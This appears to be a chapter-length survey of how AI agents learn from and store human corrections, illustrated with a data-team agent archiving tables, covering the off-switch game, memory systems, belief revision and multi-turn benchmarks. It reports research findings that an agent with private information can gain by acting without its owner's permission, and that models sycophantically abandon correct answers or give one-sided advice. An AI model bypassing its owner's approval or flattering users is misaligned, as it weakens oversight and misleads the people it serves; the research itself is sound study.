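The owner in the off-switch game knows everything relevant, but in practice the agent may have read thousands of log entries that the owner has never seen. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent with information the owner lacks can have a reason to act without permission, even if the owner is perfectly rational and both have the same goal.

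Their main example also happens to be about deleting files. A person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has code written for one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
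|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 (it crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If the assistant always asks permission without saying which code it has, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the average result is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where the average is 2. With these choices, the average result over all four cases is $(0 + 0 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1$.

They do better if the assistant runs the older code immediately and asks only about the newer code. The person, knowing this policy, can infer which code a request concerns. The average result is then $(3 - 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75$. Running the older code without asking helps because that code can do little harm, and because the person would have to guess which code a request concerned if the assistant asked about both.

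But suppose the assistant could also tell the person which code it has. The person could then decide correctly in all four cases, for an average value of $(3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2$. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can communicate everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best policies. This is another reason for the data-team agent to include its findings when it asks for approval. If it leaves them out, the owner's decision is less valuable and the agent has less reason to wait for it.

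Giving people only some of the information they lack can make an agent defer to them less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the person can see only the first digit of the version number. If the person can see the whole number, the best policy is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. The average result improves from 1 to 1.33, but the person has less control. Allowing the agent to send limited messages can also reduce the person's control. The researchers don't know how often such cases arise in practice, and their examples cover only a single decision. The findings are therefore a reason to test changes to an agent's reporting, not to avoid them.

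### Corrections that no hypothesis explains

An agent can also respond badly to a correction because the true explanation isn't among those it considers. An agent using Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with one another, so it can strongly favour one even if all of them are poor.

Suppose the boss keeps restoring tables that the agent has archived. The agent considers two explanations: the boss wants to keep large tables, or the boss wants to keep tables with many columns. The real reason, which the agent doesn't consider, is that the lawyers need anything connected with a contract. Each restoration has a probability of 2% under the first explanation and 1% under the second. If the two start out equally likely, ten independent restorations make the first $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely as the second. The agent is now 99.9% sure that the boss wants to keep large tables, even though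 that explanation gave each restoration a probability of only 2%, so it will confidently archive the next small contract table.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had a robot estimate how well it could explain each correction, as well as which explanation fitted best. They assume that a person is more likely to make a correction $c$ if it has a low cost $C_\theta(c)$ under that person's preferences:

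$$P(c \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta\, C_\theta(c)}$$

The number $\beta$ describes how closely the robot expects people's actions to match its model of their preferences. Earlier methods usually fixed $\beta$ in advance, but here the robot infers it along with $\theta$. If $\beta$ is close to zero for every $\theta$, the correction looks random under every hypothesis, and the robot learns almost nothing from it.

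The full calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing a robot arm, so they use an approximation:

1. The robot senses a push and works out how it changes the features of the planned movement that the robot knows about, such as the distance between a cup and the table.
2. It calculates the gentlest push that would have caused the same change. If the person pushed much harder than that, they were probably trying to achieve something else.
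3. It converts this comparison into a probability $w$ that its known features explain the push, using earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew.
4. It updates its estimate of the person's preferences in proportion to $w$.

If $\Phi_R$ describes the features of the planned movement, $\Phi_D$ those of the movement after the push, and $\alpha$ the usual size of an update, the last step is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta_{\text{old}} - \alpha\, w\,(\Phi_D - \Phi_R)$$

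When $w$ is 1, the robot learns as much as it would with the older method. When $w$ is 0, it keeps its previous belief. In one example, a person pushed the robot's arm to keep a cup of coffee upright, but the robot could represent only the cup's distance from the table. With the older method, it wrongly learned a preference about distance and began to move erratically. With the new method, it mostly avoided both problems, but it still didn't learn to keep the cup upright because it couldn't represent that preference.

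Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot that can't explain a correction could stop and ask for clarification or, in some settings, ignore the correction and continue. Ignoring it would be a mistake on the data team, because the boss has a reason for restoring the table even if the agent can't think of it. The agent should leave the table restored, avoid drawing a general rule from the correction, and ask, "Is there something about these tables that I'm missing?"

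Another response is to give the agent more hypotheses. Earlier assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about $10^{400}$. A larger set is more likely to include the truth, but it also makes a wrong explanation that fits easier to find. Bobu and colleagues warn that their method may then mistake a missing hypothesis for noise, and that the robot would need many varied corrections to tell the difference. This could be a particular problem for language models, which can produce a plausible reason for almost any correction. An agent could test its explanation by predicting which of the remaining tables the boss would want to keep, and asking the boss to check the list before it archives anything else.

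## What language-model agents do with a correction

Suppose the data-team agent proposes to archive a table called "rev_summary", and a colleague replies, "Finance reads that table every quarter." In an assistance game, the agent would adjust its probabilities and choose again. A language-model agent usually keeps no explicit probabilities, so the remark can affect its behaviour only if it is in the current context, is saved as a note, or is used to train the model further.

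### Three routes for one remark

| Route | How long it lasts | Where it applies | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | Until the session ends or the harness trims the text | This conversation | Say that it no longer holds, though the old remark stays in view |
| Stored note | Until someone changes or deletes it | Any task for which an agent retrieves it | Edit the note, and check other notes that relied on it |
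| Further training | Until developers retrain or replace the model | Wherever the model runs, including cases unlike the original | Return to an earlier version or train again |

Editing a note may not be enough if a conclusion drawn from the old version remains. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), answers were 90.7% accurate when a corrected fact appeared with such a conclusion and 99.6% accurate without it. A corrected error can also return. In *KEEPER* (2026), an agent fixed its recorded location and later got it wrong again.

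A team can put its notes in a file that the agent reads before every task. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) cites research in which agents followed the instructions in such files, but the files raised running costs by over 20% and did not generally improve task success.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) leaves the model unchanged because training on each user's feedback gets expensive as the number of users grows, and because a model that changes after its safety tests may no longer behave as it did in them. A narrower method edits one association in the weights. For a user with a peanut allergy, *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (2025) links "restaurants" to "peanut-free". A similar edit about "rev_summary" would be hard for colleagues to see, and someone would have to edit the model again when finance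 retired its report.

This remark is best kept in a note with the speaker's name and the date. Training makes more sense for lessons that hold in most companies, such as the lesson that 60 days without activity prove little about a quarterly report.

### How far the remark reaches

The colleague may have meant only "rev_summary", but finance may also read the other tables whose names begin with "rev_". Or the remark may have been a polite way of telling the agent to ask finance before touching anything of theirs, a procedural rule that would still apply after the quarterly report ended.

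Suppose there are eight other "rev_" tables, and the agent was 90% sure that each was unused. With the earlier values for archiving (a gain of 10 if a table is unused and a loss of 20 if it isn't), archiving each was worth 7. After the remark, the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that finance reads all of them. The chance that any one is unused falls to 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%, and archiving it is now worth 6.3 − 7.4 = −1.1. The agent can instead ask, "Does finance read the other rev_ tables too?" If the colleague knows, and asking counts as a loss of 5, asking is worth 0.7 × 8 × 7 − 5 = 34.2, compared with −8.8 for archiving all eight without asking and 0 for leaving them alone.

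Zhou, Guo and colleagues (*TellOnce*, 2026) built a system that explicitly decides whether a correction should outlast the task. It then records the behaviour the user wants, where it applies, and any conditions and exceptions. If the correction's meaning stays unclear, the system keeps the rule inactive. That is sensible for a preference about code style, but an agent that receives an unclear warning about a deletion should stop and ask.

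Another approach is to wait for more evidence. The video-editing assistant in *Designing with Cinematic Language* (2026) looks for repeated choices in similar situations and asks the user to confirm a preference before applying it. This works for camera angles, but when finance has already lost one table, a data team can't wait for it to lose another before the agent learns from the correction.

### Learning from edits

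People often correct an agent by changing its work without explaining why. Gao and colleagues' method, CIPHER, infers a written preference from such edits:

1. The agent receives a document to summarise, or notes to turn into an email, and finds the most similar earlier cases (one or five of them).
2. A language model combines the preferences stored with those cases into one description, such as "bullet points, brief".
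3. The agent writes a draft that follows the description.
4. The user edits the draft.
5. If the edits are minor, the agent stores the description it used. Otherwise, the model writes a new description that would explain the edits, and the agent stores that with the case.

The aim is to minimise the user's total editing over $T$ rounds,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_{\text{edit}}(y_t, y'_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the draft, $y'_t$ the edited version, and $\Delta_{\text{edit}}$ the smallest number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.

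GPT-4 simulated the user for 200 rounds, with preferences that depended on the type of document. The agent was never told the type. Compared with an agent that learned nothing, CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. An agent that inferred a single preference for all summaries from its early rounds caused about 35% more editing than one that learned nothing, probably because it applied one document's style to all the others.

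CIPHER still needed about five times as much editing on summaries as an agent that knew the true preferences. In a small test with three people, edits to CIPHER's summaries totalled 211 tokens on average, compared with 98 for the fully informed agent. The participants followed preferences the researchers had given them, so the test doesn't show how well CIPHER learns what someone really wants. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) notes another criticism, that people only edit drafts and never write their own. Step 5 also treats a lack of edits as agreement, although a busy boss may not have read the draft.

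An edit can have several explanations. In an example from *DoubleAgents* (2025), a user removes two people from a list of people to contact and keeps two others, both faculty members. The system records the change and its circumstances. Other reasons for the edit can then still be considered later, whereas recording "the user prefers faculty" would commit the system to one explanation.

### Remembering a correction and following it

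*TellOnce* also tests whether agents act on the corrections they have stored. Zhou and colleagues took 19 tasks from one person's history with coding agents, covering 29 of that person's preferences. Six models followed an average of 31.6% of the preferences without any notes, 42.5% with a general memory system called Mem0, and 55.0% with every rule in their context. Showing them only the relevant rules made no real difference (54.0%). When the rules also had explicit conditions and a checker examined the agents' behaviour, the models followed 70.1%. The exact numbers are uncertain because there were so few preferences, all from one person, but the agents clearly failed to follow many rules they could read.

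In a larger test with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol broke a learned preference in 39.2% of rounds with TellOnce and 81.5% with the best rival memory system. Task scores were about the same. When the model received the selected rules as text, without checks, it broke a preference in 55.5% of rounds. The data team could use a similar check by having a program compare every archive command with the notes about finance and block any match.

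*MemoSync* (2026) lets the user do some of the checking. After each turn, a separate review reports, for each note, whether the agent violated it, changed its behaviour because of it, or had no reason to use it. In one case, the review found that the agent had charged 12.5 despite a note to use whole cents, and the user could then enforce the rule.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) combines questions the agent asks before acting with corrections the user gives afterward. The questions prevented many early mistakes. The corrections mattered most after the user's preferences changed, because an agent that was confident in an old preference had no reason to ask about it.

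### Revising explicit knowledge: SAMI

SAMI is an agent that introduces online students at Georgia Tech to others with shared interests. It has served more than 11,000 users over ten semesters. It uses ChatGPT to extract facts such as hobbies and locations from students' posts, and stores them in a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. Students often asked to change what SAMI had stored, because it had misread a post or the student had moved.

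Kim, Islam and Goel (2026), in *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents*, added a second layer that handles such requests. It compares the complaint with descriptions of SAMI's tasks to find the one that probably went wrong. It then looks up the student's data and original post, classifies the problem, applies a prepared function to correct the graph, and explains the change to the student. For example, if a student whose home is Atlanta mentioned Seoul and SAMI recorded Seoul as their home, the new layer would change the entry to Atlanta.

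In 20 cases built from real student data, with errors inserted where needed, the system did everything correctly in 15. It updated the graph correctly in 18 and gave a correct explanation in all 20. It had the most trouble identifying what had gone wrong, because the feedback was deliberately short, such as "It's ML for Trading". With fuller feedback, it succeeded in all 20 cases.

The data-team agent could make the same distinction between an old error and a recent change. If finance has always read "rev_summary", the agent's way of judging tables is faulty and it needs to review its other conclusions. If finance started reading it last month, the agent needs to change only this entry. SAMI's problem is easier in one respect, because students are the best authority on where they live, while a colleague may be mistaken about what finance reads.

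### Keeping to an early guess

Agents also have to update when nobody tells them they are wrong, because people often reveal a task bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. In one instruction, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers "three hours" before it hears about the melting has to change its answer to five.

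"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" covers 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 conversations. When an instruction was split across several messages, the models scored on average 39% lower than when they received it all at once. Putting all the pieces into one message preserved 95% of the original score, so splitting the instruction had lost little information. The models' best runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled.

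The models tended to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their own wrong answers. Repeating all the information at the end raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it scored when given everything at the start. The earlier conversation therefore lowered its score even when the final message was complete. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models misunderstand users' intent rather than lack ability. Both explanations fit the finding that the same models do well when they see the whole task at once.

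Newer models still have the problem, though it seems to be smaller. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* and found a loss of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o. When they replaced the models' earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had them answer again, 50.9% of failed conversations succeeded, but 14.7% of successful ones failed. This change helped most when models had to choose software commands. It made results worse in programming, where the earlier replies probably contained useful work. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found an average loss of 11.7% across ten models with search tools.

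Real users also change their minds. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) simulated users who revealed details, revised them and switched tasks, twice each. Every conversation ended with the original task, so the original answer key still applied.

| Model | Mathematics | Database queries | Web search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0% → 80.5% | 80% → 71% | 65% → 57% | 86% → 80% |
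| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% → 82.0% | 75% → 72% | 51% → 40% | 86% → 84% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5% → 79.5% | 75% → 68% | 55% → 52% | 86% → 72% |

GPT 5.5's drop on the software tasks amounts to only three tasks out of 50. The measured losses in mathematics are more reliable, and they are striking because the problems are at primary-school level.

A change that the user considers and then rejects can still mislead a model. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a customer who wants four bags, asks about buying two, and decides to stay with four. Across eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, average accuracy was 55.4% when no change was suggested, 49.9% when the user accepted one, and 47.4% when the user rejected one. Two harmless clarifications also lowered accuracy, to 51.0%, so part of the loss comes from the extra conversation.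 But about 60% of the new errors after a rejection contained the rejected content. *When Context Changes* (2026) reports a similar fault in GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, which sometimes used outdated values even though they answered correctly when given only the current ones.

Training can help. Chen and colleagues trained small models to respond to full conversations as they would to a clean statement of the final task. This raised accuracy by 10.8 points on average, but one model got worse at ignoring rejected suggestions in mathematics. A related method in *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) brought small models to between 92% and 100% of their single-message performance. Without retraining, the data-team agent could write out the whole task after a correction, including only the instructions that still apply, and start again from that.

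### Giving up a correct belief

The opposite error is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy. Whether an agent should change its mind depends on how much more likely the remark $r$ is if the table is in use than if it isn't:

$$\frac{P(\text{used} \mid r)}{P(\text{unused} \mid r)} = \frac{P(\text{used})}{P(\text{unused})} \times \frac{P(r \mid \text{used})}{P(r \mid \text{unused})}$$

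If the agent is 90% sure that the table is unused, the odds that it is used are 1 to 9. Suppose a finance manager says the table is used, and would be 50 times as likely to say so if it were true as if it were false. The odds become 50 to 9, a probability of about 85%, and the agent should leave the table alone. A new colleague in marketing might be only three times as likely to say so if it were true, which gives a probability of 25%. The agent should then ask finance. "Are you sure?" should barely change the odds if the person asks it about right and wrong answers alike.

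Models used to change their answers far too easily when questioned. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which asking only that question led models to change 46% of their answers, averaged over ten models. The best current models do much better. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student presents correct work on a problem about forces in structures and insists that it is wrong. GPT-6 Astra confirmed the correct work in 96.5% of cases and Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5%.

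Some of the remaining failures could reflect weak engineering knowledge, so the researchers also looked only at problems that a model had solved by itself. The commercial models together still rejected the student's correct solution in 12.4% of these cases, so the ability to solve a problem only partly predicted how well a model held to a correct answer. Gemini 4 Argon rejected correct solutions least often (1.6%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro most often (25.5%).

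Rates from different tests are hard to compare because each test usually fixes the wording of the pushback, the number of turns, and whether the user names another answer. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that nearly all the rates on simple tests were close to zero, and attributes this to the tests being too easy for current models. When giving advice, however, all 102 models examined in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gave more reasons for the user's initial leaning than against it. Newer models showed no clear trend towards more sycophancy. A boss who writes "I think we can drop these" may therefore get a one-sided list of reasons to do so.

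Telling a model to put accuracy first reduces sycophancy but can make the model cold or paternalistic. In *FIGS* (2026), this instruction reduced sycophancy in all eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but seven of them became cold or paternalistic more often. About half of these new failures were severe. An agent with such an instruction might lecture the finance manager about the read log when the manager is right.

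### When colleagues disagree

CIPHER, TellOnce and SAMI each learn from one person at a time. On the data team, though, the finance manager might say that finance reads "rev_summary" every quarter, an engineer might say that the report moved to another table in June, and the boss might say to delete "rev_summary".

Authority determines who may decide, but it doesn't make a statement true. A boss who is entitled to accept the risk of breaking a report can do so, but can't make finance stop needing it. On questions of fact, the agent should give more weight to whoever is in a position to know. The engineer probably knows which table the report uses, and finance knows whether an analyst still opens the old one, so both may be right.

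An agent should replace an older statement with a newer one only if the newer one reports a change. "The report moved in June" can replace an older note, but "I don't think anyone uses it" is weaker evidence, even if it was written yesterday. The agent should also avoid counting the same evidence twice, as it would if it treated the boss as a second source when the boss was repeating what the engineer said.

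When the agent can't settle a disagreement, it can record it: "Finance manager, 3 November: read every quarter. Engineer, 5 November: report moved in June. Unresolved. Do not delete." *Always-On Agents* (2026) argues that a memory needs to hold both current and past facts, with their dates and the authority behind them, and notes that many plain-text memories don't. *Weaver* (2026), a system for answering personal questions from a user's history, instructs its model to track whose preference each passage describes, preserve conditions and counterevidence, compare conflicting values where their scopes overlap, and leave unsupported conclusions unresolved.

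A record of the disagreement lets later evidence settle it. If the log shows a read at the end of the quarter, the agent can show that read to the engineer. If it had kept only the engineer's version, it would have deleted the table by then. But unresolved notes pile up, and the agent still has to act in the meantime, so each note needs a safe default action and someone to resolve it. People may also dislike having their disagreements on file, which is a reason to record only what they said about the table.

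### What a good update looks like

A good update changes the belief by as much as the evidence warrants, reaches the cases it should and no others, and shows up in what the agent later does. *BeliefShift* (2026) draws a similar line between a revision that new evidence causes and a drift that comes from the model's tendency to agree. A company could test its agent with small variations on one request:

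| What happens | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The finance manager correctly says that finance reads the table | Leave the table and recalculate the storage saved |
| A colleague wrongly says so, and the report's code shows otherwise | Show the evidence and check with finance |
| The remark concerns a different table with a similar name | Archive the original table as planned |
| Someone suggests keeping the table, then withdraws the suggestion | Carry on as if nobody had suggested it |
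| A similar request arrives in a new session a month later | Apply the note without a reminder |

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from a right answer to a wrong one "regressive" and a change from a wrong answer to a right one "progressive". A test should include pushback against both right and wrong answers and, like AgentAbstain, give credit only when the agent handles both correctly.

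The test must also fail any agent that ignores the correction. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), one version of a task starts with the final information, while another starts with older information and corrects it along the way. Any solution based on the old information fails. In most of these tasks, however, the correction arrives before the agent has committed to an action. The data team would also need a version in which finance corrects the agent after it has archived the table, to see whether the agent restores the table and finds the reports that ran without it.

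## How stored beliefs are recorded, revised and left out of date

An agent can learn a correction accurately and still be wrong six months later if the facts change. Suppose the data-team agent has noted that finance's quarterly audit reads "rev_summary", and in March finance moves the audit to another system without telling the data team. The note is now a stale belief, meaning one that was true when the agent stored it but no longer is. The agent will keep protecting the table, which wastes a little storage. A stale note that nobody uses a table is more dangerous, because the agent could delete the table after a new report has started to read it.

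### What a revisable record contains

A bare note such as "finance uses rev_summary" is hard to revise, because nobody can tell from it who said so, when, or what else the agent has concluded from it. A more useful record has five parts:

| Part | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Finance's quarterly audit reads rev_summary | Someone can check it |
| Source | The finance manager, in a reply to the agent | The agent knows whom to ask again |
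| Dates | True since at least last year, recorded on 3 November | The agent can judge how old the claim is |
| Confidence | 95% | The agent can weigh it against a later remark |
| Dependencies | The agent concluded from it that rev_summary must stay | The agent can find what to review if the claim fails |

The source and the dependencies make up the belief's provenance, the record of where it came from and what it depends on.

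The record needs two kinds of date because the agent usually learns of a change after it happens. If finance moved the audit on 1 March and the agent heard about it on 20 April, the agent held a false belief about the audit for seven weeks. Database designers call the period when a claim was true its valid time, and the period when the database held the claim its transaction time. *post-graph-rag* (2026) keeps both, so that a company can reconstruct what its system would have answered on a given day. If the boss asks in May why the agent left the table alone on 10 April, the transaction time shows that the agent still held the old belief that day. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) describes a store that closes the old version of a note when a new one arrives and never physically removes anything, so a company that has to erase someone's personal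 data would need an exception.

Storing a confidence level is useful mainly when some evidence is more reliable than other evidence. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sees a web service time out repeatedly and stores "API X failed", which discards the possibility that the service was only limiting requests temporarily. The paper proposes keeping both explanations, each with a probability. But *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that updating probabilities did no better than keeping the latest statement on a standard memory test, which contained few unreliable or contradictory statements. Updating probabilities did better on a test with contradictions, once the system estimated each statement's reliability from its wording. Colleagues on a data team contradict each other, so their agent should probably store a confidence level with each note.

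### Withdrawing a belief when its grounds fall

In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that records the reasons for each belief and withdraws the belief when those reasons no longer hold. In the system's simplest form, each reason, called a justification, is a list of other beliefs. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications contains only beliefs that are in, and "out" otherwise. When a belief goes out, the program rechecks every belief that relied on it.

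Suppose the agent has two separate reasons to keep "rev_summary": the audit reads it, and the lawyers need it for a contract dispute. If the audit stops reading the table, the belief that the table must stay is still in, because the lawyers still need it. If the dispute is then settled, the belief goes out because the agent has no reason left to keep the table. The belief isn't necessarily false, since the agent hasn't learned that nobody uses the table.

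Language models often make mistakes when the reason for an earlier answer is withdrawn. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. The researchers then withdrew the priority and asked again. When a different candidate had the highest score, the models changed their answer correctly 93.1% of the time. When the original candidate also had the highest score, so the answer should have stayed the same, they were right only 46.7% of the time, though all of them had answered correctly before. In some of their written reasoning, the models treated the loss of priority as if it disqualified the candidate.

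Letting the models reason briefly before answering raised the figure from 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling them to review the remaining evidence added only 3.2 percentage points on average across four kinds of task. Training on such cases worked better, but mostly for the kind of task the model had trained on. These models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may do better. An agent with the same fault, told that the audit had moved, would delete a table that the lawyers still need. A program that tracks justifications avoids this if somebody has recorded both reasons for keeping the table.

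### Changing no more than necessary

A new fact can also contradict several beliefs taken together, and the agent then has to choose which to give up. Suppose it believes that the audit runs in the old system and that every audit in the old system reads the table "rev_summary". It then learns that the audit doesn't read that table. At least one of the two beliefs must be false, but the agent can't tell which by logic alone.

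The best-known theory of such choices is AGM, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets it out. An agent's beliefs form a set $K$ that contains everything that follows logically from them. Expansion, $K + p$, adds a belief $p$ and its consequences. Contraction, $K \div p$, removes $p$ and whatever else must go so that the remaining beliefs no longer imply it. Revision, $K * p$, adds $p$ while keeping the set consistent, which the agent can do by first removing the opposite of $p$:

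$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

Under the guiding principle of minimal change, the agent should give up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible. When it can choose which beliefs to give up, it should keep the more "entrenched" ones, which explain more or are more useful. A general rule about audits is more entrenched than a fact about where one audit runs, so the agent would keep the rule and conclude that the audit has moved.

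The standard objection concerns a principle called recovery, which requires that an agent that removes a belief and later adds it back regain everything it lost. Suppose someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had a child at all. A reliable source then reports that she did have a child. Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for this was the novel.

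This happens because the original set also contained "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which follows from "she had a son". Minimal change keeps that conditional. A truth maintenance system would have dropped it when it dropped the novel as a source, but AGM doesn't record where beliefs come from. Recovery need not hold for a belief base, which is a finite list of explicit beliefs without all their consequences. An agent's notes are much closer to a belief base.

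AGM also requires the agent to accept every new statement, which is a poor rule when colleagues can be mistaken. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) points out that exact revision can take an impractical amount of computation in the worst case. AGM is therefore more useful as a standard for judging a memory system than as a design for one.

### How agents' memory works today

*MemFactory* (2026) describes a typical design for storing and retrieving an agent's notes:

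1. An extractor reads a conversation and saves facts, experiences and lessons as short notes.
2. An updater compares each new note with the existing ones and chooses to add it, change an old note, delete an old note, or do nothing.
3. When a request arrives, a retriever finds the notes closest to it in meaning and puts them in the model's context. A second model may reorder them.

Some systems also merge notes between conversations. *DyadMem* (2026) instructs the model to list every part of the old notes that still holds, include each part in the merged note, and only then delete the originals.

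Designers tend to make the updater cautious. *MemSkill* (2026) allows a deletion only when the evidence is explicit and by default changes nothing when in doubt. *MemGuard* (2026) by default adds a note instead of changing an existing one, to avoid overwriting valid history. These rules prevent careless losses, but they let old and new notes pile up side by side. *MemRSI* (2026) instead has the agent overwrite a note that was never true. If the note was true but the facts have changed, for example because finance moved the audit, the agent should keep it and add another that gives both arrangements and the date of the change.

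The retriever can't tell a current note from an old one. It represents the request and each note as lists of numbers, $q$ and $m$, which a model has learned to place close together when texts have similar meanings. A common measure of closeness is

$$\text{sim}(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert m \rVert}$$

This formula doesn't account for whether a note is still true. If the boss asks, "Can we archive rev_summary?", the note "Finance's audit reads rev_summary every quarter" will score very high. The note that matters, "Finance went live on its new ledger on 1 March", will score lower because it doesn't mention the table. Favouring recent notes helps only partly, since many old facts are still true and many new notes are irrelevant.

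*Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) lists other designs that deal with change more directly. One of them, APEX-MEM, never overwrites anything and works out the current state when someone asks for it. Another, TOKI, resolves contradictions as they arise and keeps the overridden facts in an audit record.

### Changes that nobody announces

A memory system can handle "the audit no longer reads rev_summary" fairly easily. People more often mention an event and leave its consequences unsaid. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios of this kind, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In one, a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. Three questions then test the assistant:

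- whether it notices the change ("Does the user still commute by cycling?");
- whether it rejects a false premise ("Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?");
- whether it acts on the new state ("Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?").

Some changes give the same fact a new value, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In knock-on changes, one fact undermines a different one, as with the broken leg. Finance's new ledger is a knock-on change for "rev_summary". Each entry in the table gives the percentage correct for same-fact changes before the slash and for knock-on changes after it.

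| System | Notices | Rejects the premise | Acts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 17 / 3.5 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
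| GPT-4o-mini with Zep | 10 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 19 / 3 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

False premises hurt performance the most. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always noticed that a fact had changed when asked about it directly, but it accepted the outdated version in 70% of cases when the question assumed it. People often ask such questions at work. If a manager writes "Since the audit needs rev_summary, what would a second copy cost?" when the audit no longer needs it, the agent will probably give a price without correcting the premise.

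Most of the add-on memory systems didn't help. Zep keeps its facts in a network with dates but scored below the plain model, probably because dates help little if nothing prompts the system to close the old entry. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem, the best of the existing systems, more closely. For the direct questions and the false premises, it retrieved the new evidence in 77.5% of cases, but usually ranked the old evidence first. The problem began when LightMem stored the new evidence. In 60.5% of cases, the relevant old note was among the three it compared with the new one, but it marked only 3.3% of those old notes as needing an update.

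Their prototype, CUPMem, therefore checks its old notes when new information arrives instead of when someone asks a question. It identifies possible changes in the user's situation, then searches for old notes on the same subjects and on others that the changes could affect. A language model classifies each of these notes as still valid, stale, in need of replacement, or uncertain. When answering, the system uses only the active notes as current facts, and it challenges a question that relies on a stale one.

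CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, mostly by improving how well it noticed changes and rejected false premises. It was much weaker at acting on the new state, a task on which Gemini 3.1 Pro did better without CUPMem. CUPMem cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. It also relies on a fixed list of subjects, such as health and location. A company would need its own list, covering systems, owners and reports, and would have to know in advance which entries affect others.

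The models tested are no longer the newest, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best agents of December 2026 perform. Some scenarios also require a bold inference. In one, a user accustomed to life in Portland finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the assistant is expected to conclude that the user no longer lives there. But the user could be on holiday, so a sensible assistant would ask.

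### When the old fact is still in view

A model may still answer wrongly when the new fact has been retrieved and is explicitly marked as replacing the old one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models numbered statements and told them that a higher number replaces a lower one on the same subject. As they raised the amount of retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens (about four statements to 34), the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 45% to 32%, even though the text always included the newest statement.

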